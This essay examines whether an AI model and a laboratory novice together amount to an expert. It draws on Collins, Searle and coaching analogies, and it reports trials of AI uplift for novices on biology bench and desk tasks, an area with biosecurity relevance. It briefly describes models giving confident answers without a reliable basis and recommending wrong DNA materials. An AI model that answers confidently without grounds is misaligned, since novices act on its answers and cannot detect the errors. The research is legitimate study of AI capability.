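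Clark shows that an unequal partner can be part of a system, but not that the system can recover when that partner fails. When his own memory becomes unreliable, he can notice and start writing things down. A novice whose model fails has no comparable remedy and may not even realise that it has failed. An unequal system may therefore be enough for a mind but not for an expert, since much of an expert's value lies in coping when things go wrong.

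A model that sees the bench might repair misunderstandings itself instead of leaving the novice to do it. Collins's word processor in 2008 could not detect that its user was confused. If a novice says "the blue one looks funny", a current model can find the tube in the picture and work out what the novice means. Collins's complaint that the machine never accommodates the person is out of date for this sort of repair.

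Other repairs are harder because several things have to go right in turn. The camera must show the fault, the model must recognise it as one and respond in time, and the novice must be able to carry out the correction. The 5% shortfall in the dye task is too small to see, so its repair fails at the first step. The instruction "Let the plunger up more slowly" helps only if speed was the problem and the novice can control their thumb well enough to follow it.

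A model can also miss a fault for a reason that better cameras won't fix. Collins and Thorne report that Nikhil Anand gave GPT-4o a variant of Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, in which someone puts a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope and opens the box a day later. Asked for the probability that the cat is alive, the model answered 50%. People have written so much about the original cat, which starts out alive, that the model gave the usual answer even though this cat was already dead. Researchers call this overshadowing. At the bench, a model might similarly report that a tube looks normal because that is the usual result at that step. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, so this is a reason to test newer models on odd-looking tubes rather than to assume that they would fail.

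If models do become good at repair, the inequality will remain but run the other way. The model will correct the novice, who will rarely be able to correct it, and the novice will be to the model roughly what Clark's finger is to Clark. Clark could still count the two as one system, but it would be odd to credit the pair with the expertise when nearly all of it came from the model. Collins would also deny that the model was an expert, because it had never joined a community, although he would find it harder to say what its performance lacked.

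### A novice in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and passes them back. The people outside think a native speaker is answering, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

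According to the "systems reply" to Searle, the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper, and the man is only one part of it. This is very close to the claim that a model and a novice form one expert. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Other critics propose putting the program in a robot with a camera. Searle replies that the camera would only supply the man with more symbols.

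The novice at the bench understands more of the instructions than the man in Searle's Chinese room does, because they are in a language the novice knows and concern tubes the novice can see. But the novice doesn't know the reason for each step. Searle's man also does all the processing himself, using a rule book, whereas the model does most of the processing at the bench. So if anything in the pair understands dilution, it is probably the model, though Searle would deny that the model understands it.

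Searle's answer to the systems reply is much weaker when applied to bench work. Suppose a novice memorised every instruction that the model would give in response to every possible view of the bench, and then worked alone. This is impossible in practice, but so is memorising the rules for Chinese, which Searle's answer assumes. The novice could then make the dilutions wherever the pair could, and most laboratories would be glad to have such a technician. Searle's argument is about understanding, but contributory expertise is an ability. Whether the dye in the sixth tube has the right concentration doesn't depend on what anyone understood while making it.

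Collins has a better account of where blindly following instructions stops working. He and the philosopher Martin Kusch divide actions into "mimeomorphic" and "polimorphic", which Collins and Thorne illustrate with a salute and a greeting. A salute is mimeomorphic because anyone who repeats the movement has saluted. A greeting is polimorphic because it has to change with the company and the occasion, and someone who repeats the same one regardless may seem to be joking or hostile.

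Transferring liquid is mostly like saluting. Judging whether a dilution series is good enough is more like greeting, because it depends on what the series is for and what other people in the field would accept. If Collins is right, the pair could become very good at transferring liquid and still be unreliable at judging the series. His argument, unlike Searle's, suggests a difference that an experimenter could look for.

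Collins's argument also doesn't depend on Searle's conclusion about understanding. Collins imagines a newborn who can read and who gets the whole internet instead of a family. The baby is conscious, but nobody guides it on which of the conflicting voices to believe, so it never forms a stable picture of the world. If that is right, making a language model conscious wouldn't make it an expert. Collins and Thorne don't try to settle whether models understand anything, and call them astonishingly convincing zombies "at worst".

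### The Turing test since 2008

In the 2008 exchange, Collins wrote that no machine had come near passing "even so simple a thing as the Turing Test", and he took this as a sign that machines lacked socialisation. Machines have since passed it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then judge which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. With the same prompt, they picked LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was statistically no different from how often they picked the humans it competed against. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, and models also passed in 15-minute conversations.

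Some details fit Collins's view. Without the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. Someone who grew up among people wouldn't need to be told. The university's own students were also slightly better judges than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about campus life. Collins would expect this, since members of a group know what to ask an impostor.

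However, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which draws on Collins and Evans's imitation games, reports that a language model passed a Turing test in a more local setting, Finland.

Collins was therefore wrong that machines would have to be brought up like babies to talk like people, because GPT-4.5 was not. This does less damage to his case against the pair, since he has always held that fluent talk can exist without practical skill. But it does weaken the argument that a machine can't do something because it was never socialised, so applying that argument to bench work now requires evidence from the bench.

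Rapaport (2026) argues that whether we take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That attitude may be sensible in conversation, but it is risky at the bench, because a novice who takes the model for a chemist has little chance of finding out if that is wrong.

### What Collins says about language models

In 2008 Collins said that AI researchers should stop trying to copy an isolated brain and instead build a "culture sucker", a machine that draws its knowledge from a community. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (written in 2023, published in 2024), he agrees that large language models come closer to this kind of socialisation than any earlier AI. He used to object that AI had no socialisation, but now he objects that it gets the wrong kind. Families and research groups give newcomers a stable world by keeping most voices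 out, whereas the internet has every voice at once. Developers then try to correct the result by having people rate the model's answers, and Collins compares these people to surrogate parents who arrive late.

Collins's example was a question about himself. ChatGPT credited him with six books. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one apparently didn't exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. A referee objected that a newer version no longer made these mistakes, so the paper was already out of date. Collins replied that the referee should explain what had changed inside the system. He added that a critic who turns out to be wrong can still be useful, as Hubert Dreyfus was when he predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but someone deciding whether to trust the pair needs to know how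 often the model is wrong now, and the referee's observation is more useful for that than Collins allows.

Collins and Thorne go further and argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing more down, and that models fail as soon as they meet a kind of question nobody has discussed. They allow that better design and training can also improve a model's performance. Their claim is still too strong for the models of late 2026, which have solved problems that no human had solved. It is also hard to refute, because a model's failure at a new puzzle counts as evidence that it depends on human writing, while a later model's success can be explained by saying that somebody must have written about the puzzle or corrected the model by hand.

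The most recent paper in the series, *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), by Collins, Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds. Six are simple technical mistakes, four arise from the way models interact with people, and three are failures of reflexivity, which include failing to judge one's own knowledge. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis. If the novice's sleeve hides a tube, the model ought to ask for a better view. A confident guess would be worse than no answer, because the novice would probably act on it.

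Collins argues that a machine that is usually impressive but occasionally makes a devastating mistake becomes harder to resist as it becomes more fluent. He cites the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted branch managers of theft and fraud based on evidence from faulty accounting software. Many of the managers knew the figures were wrong but couldn't get anyone to believe them, even though the software couldn't hold a conversation. A novice with a bad dilution wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

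Some new evidence counts against Collins's view that models have no access to what experts pass on in speech. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers had a model extract tacit knowledge from experts' conversations. Its account improved the quality of later responses more than the experts' own accounts of what they knew, and in a second study it helped to pass the knowledge on to novices. So a model may not need 40 years among physicists to pick up some of what they never write down, if somebody records them talking. But it could pass on only what came up in the conversation. A recording of chemists at work would help with the dye task if, for example, one of them had happened to mention that letting the plunger up too fast is a mistake.

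## The case that the model is only a coach or a manager

Someone who had never held a pipette could still pass on the chemists' tip about the plunger, and it might help the novice. Collins has long been interested in people who improve work they don't do themselves. Some sports coaches never played, and the managers of large physics projects direct research they have never contributed to. If the model belongs with them, it may have genuine expertise, but not the expertise of the person doing the work. Calling the pair one expert would then conflate coaching with playing, which football clubs treat as separate jobs.

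Whether the model is like a coach or a manager also depends on whether the novice is like a player or a member of staff. People usually make the comparison with only the model in mind.

### Coaches who never played

Collins's separation principle is that a person can understand a practice through language alone. This would explain how a coach can know good tennis without being able to play it. Collins (2011) introduced the term "special interactional expert" in *Language and practice*, and Collins and Evans later listed non-player coaches as examples, along with sociologists and high-level journalists.

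In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) recalls that Hubert Dreyfus entertained the idea that coaches and commentators can't do their jobs unless they have played at the highest level. Collins calls this absurd, and the many good coaches who were mediocre players support his view. But those coaches had at least played, which a model hasn't. Collins's imitation games don't show that someone who has never played can coach, because they didn't test whether anyone improved under the pretenders' coaching.

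Coaching also takes more than fluency. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), Evan Selinger and John Mix object that Collins treats activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equals in knowledge, and they think this weakens his concept. Collins and Evans report that Selinger and Mix also suggested that some of these people have a further skill at discussing other people's expertise and translating between communities. Collins and Evans find the suggestion reasonable, but they call this skill "interactive ability" and keep it separate from interactional expertise.

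A coach needs to know how to explain a skill so that a beginner can act on the explanation. A tennis correspondent may be fluent about the game and have no idea how to get a beginner to loosen their grip. Rousse and Scapini (2026) write in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that coaches and teachers are usually good at putting their judgement into words, though no explanation captures everything behind it. Models seem strong here. If "let the plunger up more slowly" has no effect, a model can rephrase the instruction a dozen ways without losing patience.

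Collins has never settled how to classify these roles. In 2015 he and Evans wrote that it was unclear whether managers were special interactional experts or contributory experts drawing on experience from elsewhere, and that it didn't seem to matter much. A year later, Collins and colleagues tried to list every way of contributing to a technological decision. Their tables have no separate row for coaches, and in a footnote on the border between the two main kinds of expertise, they set managers aside as "a more complicated case".

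By 2020 Collins was asking whether managing, coaching and influential literary criticism might each be a practice in its own right. People get better at managing and coaching by doing them, which is also how they acquire a practice. He suggested it might help to separate contributions that depend on bodily tacit knowledge from those that don't. But he left the question open and added that nothing of practical importance seemed to depend on it.

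Whether coaching counts as a practice matters a little for the pair. If coaching is a practice, a model that reliably improves people's pipetting is competent at it, and someone could argue that the bench has a contributory expert after all. But the model would be an expert in coaching, and being a good swimming coach doesn't make someone a swimmer. The original claim was about expertise in chemistry.

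### Managers and referred expertise

Managers raise a harder problem than coaches do, because they make decisions. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) consider the director of a new large scientific project, who must make technical decisions about sciences in which he or she has never done research. The scientists who have done the research must accept and respect those decisions. Drawing on interviews with two directors, they conclude that managers do this seemingly impossible job by combining interactional expertise in the new field with "referred expertise" from an old one. They think the same may be true of management in general. An appendix with Jeff Shrager compares referred expertise with contributory expertise.

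Gary Sanders had this kind of career himself. According to Cohen's *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview*, he took a doctorate in high-energy physics at MIT in 1971 and worked on particle experiments in Germany and the United States. He was the project manager for LIGO by 1998 and was managing the Thirty Meter Telescope by 2010. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their book, defines referred expertise as the indirect application of contributory expertise from one domain within another, and gives a physicist running a telescope project as the example.

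So a referred expert must first have been a contributory expert somewhere. A manager like Sanders and a sociologist like Collins could both talk fluently about LIGO, but the main difference between them is that only Sanders had built experiments.

In 2016 Collins and colleagues concluded that the term "referred expertise" covered two abilities. The first, "technical referred expertise", is applying the technical knowledge of one field, such as high-energy physics, to another, such as gravitational-wave physics. It requires fluency in the new field, because the newcomer has to work out how the old knowledge bears on it. The second, "referred discrimination", is judgement about people. A manager who has spent years among scientists knows that the champion of one approach will often insist that rival ideas can't work and that the favoured one is simple and ready to use. A skilled manager can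 tell when to discount such claims without knowing much about the new field.

*Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book in Physics World, criticizes them for leaving referred expertise undeveloped even though much depends on it. To referee a paper on gravitational waves, the reviewer would choose a physicist from another field over a sociologist fluent enough to pass the imitation game. The reviewer thinks experience of doing physics, which brings general skills in mathematics, instruments and data, should count for more than a qualitative grasp of what the specialists care about.

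This seems right, at least for papers with much mathematics in them. It also suggests asking what technical work the model has done, rather than whether it is fluent in chemistry. A fluent model with no practical experience of anything would be in the sociologist's position, while one that had done some other technical work well would be closer to the physicist from another field.

### Whether a model has anything to refer

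Programming is the most obvious field in which a model could be a contributory expert. Rousse and Scapini count generating software at massive scale among the things that AI systems now do. A model that writes a program has done the work and not just talked about it, because the program either runs or fails. If ability is the only test, a model that programs competently is therefore a contributory expert.

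Collins could reply that the model never joined a community of programmers, but this reply is weaker for programming than for chemistry. Collins and colleagues admit that they still can't separate interactional from contributory expertise in fields such as literary criticism, where the practice is hard to distinguish from the language. Programming isn't quite like that, but most of its practice is writing, so a model trained on text lacks much less of it than of bench work.

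Data analysis is a second candidate, and the food-dye task shows what a model might carry over from it. A person used to analysing data who saw the novice's 5% shortfall would probably divide each reading by the one before and wonder why the ratios all fell slightly below 0.5. The ratios wouldn't establish the cause, since the instrument might not respond in exact proportion to the strength of the dye, but they would be a good reason to measure a solution of known strength.

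Programmers similarly run new code on a case where they already know the answer before they trust it. A model that recognised the known solution as the same sort of test would be using technical referred expertise in exactly the 2016 paper's sense, provided it also understood enough about dilutions to see the parallel.

Still, the model's change of field is bigger than Sanders's was. Particle experiments and gravitational-wave detectors both involve large physical apparatus that somebody has to build and get working. Software has no physical problems like a drop of liquid clinging to the outside of a pipette tip. Someone with experience only in software would know a lot about checking results but very little about what goes wrong with physical materials, and would have to learn that from reading. Analysis of the readings can show that something is wrong with the dye series, but tracing the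 problem to the novice's thumb on the plunger takes knowledge of pipettes.

It is harder to say whether a model has any referred discrimination. A laboratory supervisor learns that a beginner who says "yes, I mixed it" may have tilted the tube only once. Models have been trained on a great deal of writing about how people exaggerate and forget, but they haven't run a laboratory. A camera reduces the need for this judgement, because the model can look at the tube instead of relying on the novice's word. The model still needs that judgement when the camera can't help, such as when a novice reports that the plunger "felt fine".

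Even a model with no expertise to bring from another trade might be useful as an ambassador. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) describes gravitational-wave physicists who spent time among astronomers, learned how they thought, and then spoke for them in the physicists' own meetings. In December 2016 one member of the gravitational-wave collaboration emailed the others that their astronomer partners would prefer more alerts about possible detections to fewer. The paper calls this the ambassadorial model. Unlike referred experts, who bring a trade they already had, ambassadors learn a second trade by visiting its practitioners.

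A model can tell a novice that a chemist would want a known solution measured at this point, much as an ambassador would. But the physicists who served as ambassadors had learned by living among the astronomers, while the model has learned mostly by reading what chemists write, which weakens the comparison.

### What sort of worker the novice is

The 2016 tables include two ways to contribute to a field's technical work without understanding the field or having interactional expertise in it.

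The first is to supply "deliverables". Experts in one field bring in someone from another field to do a specified job, such as solving a set of equations or analysing some data, and take responsibility for fitting the result into their own work. *Trading zones revisited* gives the example of installing a seismometer of a stated sensitivity at a stated place. The installer needn't know that there is a gravitational-wave detector nearby, or that the physicists will use the readings to discard data that ground movement has spoiled. In a deliberately brutal comparison, the paper likens such people to galley slaves, who could row without knowing that they were moving a ship.

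The second is "support and facilitation". The laboratory can't function without heating, so it depends on the truck driver who delivers the fuel. The driver has real skills, including specialised ones for carrying hazardous chemicals, but nobody would call the driver a physicist.

The novice resembles all these people in not needing to know the purpose of the work. In other respects the fit is poor:

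| Worker | What the worker brings | If the work is done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometer installer | A trade, learned elsewhere | The physicists can't tell which data to discard |
| Fuel-truck driver | Driving, and handling dangerous loads | The laboratory gets cold |
| Galley rower | Strength | The ship slows down |
| Novice making dilutions | An adult's ordinary dexterity and common sense | The result is wrong |

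The installer and the driver are better at their jobs than the people who hired them. The novice is better at pipetting than the model, but not than anyone else. But the novice's work is much closer to the scientific result than the driver's. Collins's categories don't include someone who does the central manual work of a field without skill from that field or any other, probably because no laboratory would normally give that work to such a person.

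Treating the novice as a supplier of deliverables also demands a lot of the model. In such an arrangement, only the people receiving the work need to understand how to fit it in with the rest. Collins and colleagues add that if the job requires some shared understanding, the receiving experts have to provide it by becoming fluent in the supplier's trade. At the bench, the model must therefore understand hand movements well enough to specify them for someone who has never made them.

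The Cardiff group hired a software firm to write the program for its imitation games and expected the firm to adjust the program as it came to understand what the research needed. The firm did only what the group could formally specify in advance and charged extra for any changes. Since nobody can specify everything in advance in research, the group eventually employed its own programmer, who became part of the team. The group concluded that a project should bring expertise into the team, rather than buy it from outside, wherever that expertise can't be fully specified at the outset.

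A model that sees the bench avoids part of this problem because it can change its instructions after every movement, so it doesn't have to foresee everything. But the Cardiff group wanted a programmer whose understanding would grow. The novice may not learn much in an afternoon, in which case every adjustment has to come from the model.

Collins and Evans put the difference more generally. They call a division of labour "complex" when people can coordinate only if they understand each other's practical work, and non-complex otherwise. The laboratory and the fuel-truck driver have a non-complex division of labour, since they need only a delivery date and a signature. Two physicists working on different parts of a detector have a complex one, because each must see how a change in one part affects the other. Non-complex arrangements suit actions like Collins's salute, but Collins and Evans add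 that attempts to coordinate people this way succeed much less often than people used to think.

Much of the dye task does not look complex. A novice can follow the instruction "Put the tip in the third tube" without understanding dilution. The work becomes complex when something happens that the instructions didn't mention and the novice has to judge whether it matters. Suppose the tip touches the bench on its way to the tube. A technician working for a chemist would know that the chemist might care. A novice wouldn't, and with a text-only model the incident would go unreported.

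A camera turns some complex coordination into non-complex coordination by letting the model make judgements the novice would otherwise have to make, but it doesn't make the novice more expert. The model can't take over judgements that depend on something the camera misses, and those are the moments when a technician would help.

All this makes the model look more like an unusual kind of manager than a coach. *Trading zones revisited* is also pessimistic about projects in which many specialists contribute without understanding each other or the goal. Such a project can work only if the manager is "a person of remarkable abilities", with at least interactional expertise in every discipline involved. Few people are fluent in optics, statistics and organic chemistry at once. Models come much closer to this breadth than any single manager, even if Collins would dispute their depth.

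But a manager also answers for the work. Rousse and Scapini use the term "orchestration expertise" for the skill of directing AI systems to do jobs that the person directing them couldn't do. That person must judge the result, vouch for it and put things right when it fails. At the bench the roles are reversed, with the model directing and the novice carrying out the work. The model can judge the dye series, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to make amends for a bad one. The novice could be held to account but is in no position to vouch for the result. The scientists on Collins and Sanders's projects had to be able to respect a manager's decisions and were qualified to refuse them, whereas a novice mostly just complies.

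### A coach needs a player

A coach of professional athletes works with people who can already play. When the coach notices that a tennis player's toss is drifting to the left, the player can correct it because she has served many thousands of times. The advice can be short because she already knows how to do the rest. It would not help someone holding a racket for the first time.

People do coach beginners. Swimming teachers take on children who can't swim, and some of these teachers may be better at teaching than at swimming. But children need weeks of trying before they can swim, even if the teacher explains it well at the first lesson. Once they have learned, they can swim with no teacher present, so the ability belongs to the child rather than to the child and teacher together.

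If the model is only a coach, then with enough sessions the novice should become a competent technician. At that point there would be an expert at the bench, or the beginnings of one, but there wouldn't be one during the first session. The argument that the pair forms one expert has to hold from the first session, because it assumes that any adult can supply the hands.

Performance can also improve without any learning. Rousse and Scapini mention carbon-plated running shoes, which make a marathon runner faster without teaching the runner anything. They also describe how one of their daughters, aged eight, made a complete song in an afternoon using one AI system for the words and another for the music. They think she learned how to direct the tools and tell when the lyrics matched what she meant, though she didn't learn to compose. A novice might likewise leave the bench good at holding tubes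 up to a camera and asking for clarification but no better at pipetting. In that case, the model would be more like the shoes than like a coach.

Some of the best evidence that people can help with work they don't do comes from the steel industry. Cardiff University's *Publications* summarises Rodrigo Ribeiro's study of three interpreters who spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one. The job required interactional expertise in steel-making, and Ribeiro thinks the interpreters acquired it more easily because they worked physically close to the steel-making. They also kept relations cordial between people whose customs and beliefs might have clashed.

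This suggests that being near the work helps someone learn to talk about it, so a camera may help a model do the same. But the interpreters were carrying knowledge between two steel companies, from people who could make steel to people in the same trade. More fluent interpreting wouldn't have saved the plant if the Brazilian company had sent people from outside the trade to run the furnaces.

A closer comparison might be an instructor on the radio who talks a passenger through landing a small plane after the pilot has collapsed. This could well succeed, especially in light winds, but few people would say afterwards that the passenger and the instructor had together been a pilot. They would say that the instructor was very good and the passenger kept calm.

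If the pair is one expert and the novice only supplies the hands, replacing the novice with a trained technician should make little difference as long as the model stays the same. If the model is a coach, the technician should do considerably better, especially on steps that depend on touch.

### The ski instructor

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson suggested that a ski instructor might know how to perform a difficult stunt without being able to perform it. If so, the model might know how to pipette even though it has no hands, and the objection that it can't do the work would be weaker.

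Whether the instructor has know-how depends on what know-how is. Intellectualists hold that it is knowledge of a fact, and the instructor does know that a certain way of moving is a way to do the stunt. But a person could learn that fact from a book, so intellectualists usually add that the knower must think of the movement in a "practical way". Critics say nobody has clearly explained what this means. Anti-intellectualists hold that know-how is a kind of ability. Someone who knows how to swim, for example, exercises that knowledge directly by swimming. On this view, the instructor knows how people do the stunt, or how to teach it, but not how to do it.

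A sensible compromise is to allow two senses of "know-how". An instructor may have it in the sense that she reliably recognises the right way to ski a course in record time, even if she can't ski it that way herself. In the performing sense, know-how includes reliably doing the thing. For some activities, a person can't have one kind without the other. It is hard to imagine somebody who knows how to add one to a number but can't do it.

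The steps of the dye task divide in the same way. A model that knows how to calculate the sixth concentration can calculate it. At best, it knows pipetting the way the instructor knows the stunts, and perhaps not even that well. We naturally picture the instructor as an old skier with bad knees who could once do at least the easier stunts and remembers what they felt like, whereas the model has never pipetted.

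The novice's body doesn't supply the performing know-how that the model lacks. A defender of the pair could accept that the model lacks it and argue that the two have both halves of know-how between them, because the model knows the way and the novice has a working body. But people have working bodies before they acquire any performing know-how.

An old argument against intellectualism helps to show why. If using know-how always meant first considering a proposition about what to do, it would lead to an endless regress, because considering a proposition is itself an action and would require know-how, and so another proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes this regress and Stanley and Williamson's reply that the premise linking action to know-how is plausible only for intentional actions.

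Whether or not the argument refutes intellectualism, it shows that instructions have to end in something the listener can do without being told how. "Transfer the liquid" can become "press the plunger to the first stop", and that can become "push down with your thumb until you feel resistance". That last instruction can't be broken down much further. If the novice's thumb isn't steady enough, another sentence won't steady it, and the novice has to practise.

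This hardly matters for steps that any adult can do, such as picking up a tube or reading a label aloud. For those, the model's knowledge and the novice's body add up to the whole ability. But an instructor who can't do the stunt may be a great help to a good skier who can almost do it, while nobody would expect that instructor and a person who had never put on skis to perform it together.

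## Whether novices with AI succeed at the bench

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work at lab benches in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. About half of them could ask AI models for help. The experiment is the largest of its kind and gives the best evidence so far on what a novice with a model can do, though the models mostly answered typed questions and didn't watch the work.

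### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI models. A computer program then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions.

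The participants were trained only in safety. For each of five tasks, they had a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site also reports success rates for the separate tasks:

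| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing dye dilutions | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The four successes support the claim that a novice with a model can sometimes get the result. They are weak evidence that the pairing is responsible, since five people succeeded without a model. A 5% success rate is also far from reliable.

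But the trial is weaker evidence about the effect of AI than its size suggests, because so few people in either group finished. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

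The trial also had no group of trained scientists, so although it measured uplift, it does not show how close the best novices came to an expert's standard.

### Dye dilutions with real novices

The first task was a longer version of the food-dye example used earlier. Each participant prepared 15 samples and passed only if every dilution was within 5% of its target, with similarly little variation between repeats. The novice in that example, whose sixth tube was about 14% too weak, would have failed. Many of the actual participants also failed at first. On the second day, the researchers introduced an easier standard of 10% so that people could move on to other tasks.

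Most people eventually met the stricter standard. Those who passed needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without it. Saving three attempts is useful, but the typical successful novice with AI still failed about four times before passing, which counts against the view that the model and the novice form an expert from their first session. The novices seem to have been learning to pipette, and most of those without a model also learned.

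Unlike the novice in the example, neither group had to think of comparing the samples with a reference standard, because staff did it for them.

### Further along, but rarely finished

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tested this and three other tasks separately, without adjusting for the number of tests, so the results are good but not conclusive evidence of a benefit.

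More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, though they had no mentor either. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, who shows them how to keep the work sterile and how healthy cells look. The result fits Reyes-Galindo and Duarte's suggestion that a lone person could pick up mechanical skill by watching enough competent performances, which are plentiful on the internet. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that tacit knowledge of this kind passes only from person to person.

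The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the model the true figure has a 95% probability of falling in that range. The probability that AI helped was about 86%, but it might have had no effect or even done some harm. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to treat it as a good guess rather than a test.

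They also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all except the final step of the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has also passed the first three, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead for some time. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

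A novice with a model therefore seems to start more easily and get further, without being much more likely to finish. This benefits someone learning laboratory work, but it weakens the claim that the two form an expert, because finishing is most of what people want from an expert.

In this trial, people who did better on a test of reasoning with visual patterns were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The relationship was about equally strong in the two groups, though less certain in the AI group. The novice's own ability therefore seems to have mattered even with a model's help, but the argument for the pair also assumes that more or less any adult can supply the hands.

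### When a novice can't tell that the answer is wrong

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices gained so little from the models because they couldn't recognise wrong or incomplete answers and didn't know what to ask next. A trained biologist can discard bad suggestions. The trial didn't test this explanation directly, since no trained biologists took part, but the DNA task gives it some support. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

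A later study of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), shows how much damage this did. For that study, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND analyzed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before touching any equipment, participants in the DNA task had to choose which pieces to join and how. This can be done entirely on a computer, so it should have suited the models well.

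In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. But many also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed which they used. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used a wrong method. The remaining 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

Among people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who ended up with a good plan may also have been more careful workers. Even so, bad advice caused a good part of the failure that looked like a lack of manual skill.

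The original argument's second premise was that the model supplies the knowledge, and for this task the models of mid-2025 often didn't. The trial's low success rate is therefore poor evidence that novices' lack of manual skill is the main obstacle. It is still some evidence, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed.

It is also relevant to how the novice and the model check each other. Seifert and Hutchins's navigation teams caught nearly all their mistakes because the person who received a bad number usually knew enough to doubt it. Here, nearly half of the participants who requested materials were still working from the wrong pieces of DNA in their final attempt.

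### The same models at a desk

A computer-based study from the same month found a much larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use models, mostly of the same generation as those in the bench trial. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a more than threefold increase in the success rate, compared with the bench trial's estimate of 1.4-fold on the same measure. The odds of success rose 4.16-fold (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

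Novices with AI outscored trained biologists on three of the four sets of written questions for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison wasn't quite even.

On most sets of questions, the best model alone did better than novices with AI. On one set about molecular biology, the model scored 49% and the novices 25%. The clearest exception was a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early. These results suggest that adding a novice to a model usually makes the result worse when the task involves no hands-on work.

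The study also supports the idea that novices can't judge the answers they get. Although 83% reported checking the models' output, novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely certain of an answer. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is sensible at a desk if the model is usually better than its user, but it also means the user contributes little.

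It may also explain much of the gap between the two studies. A novice at a desk can hand in the model's answer unchanged, but at the bench somebody has to turn the answer into movements, notice how they went and tell the model, and something can be lost at each step. Zhang and colleagues call the transfer from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question.

Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because trained people seem to have a similar problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. These researchers should be better than novices at spotting bad advice, so some of the difficulty must come from the bench itself, or from how little of it reaches the model.

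### Photographs and YouTube

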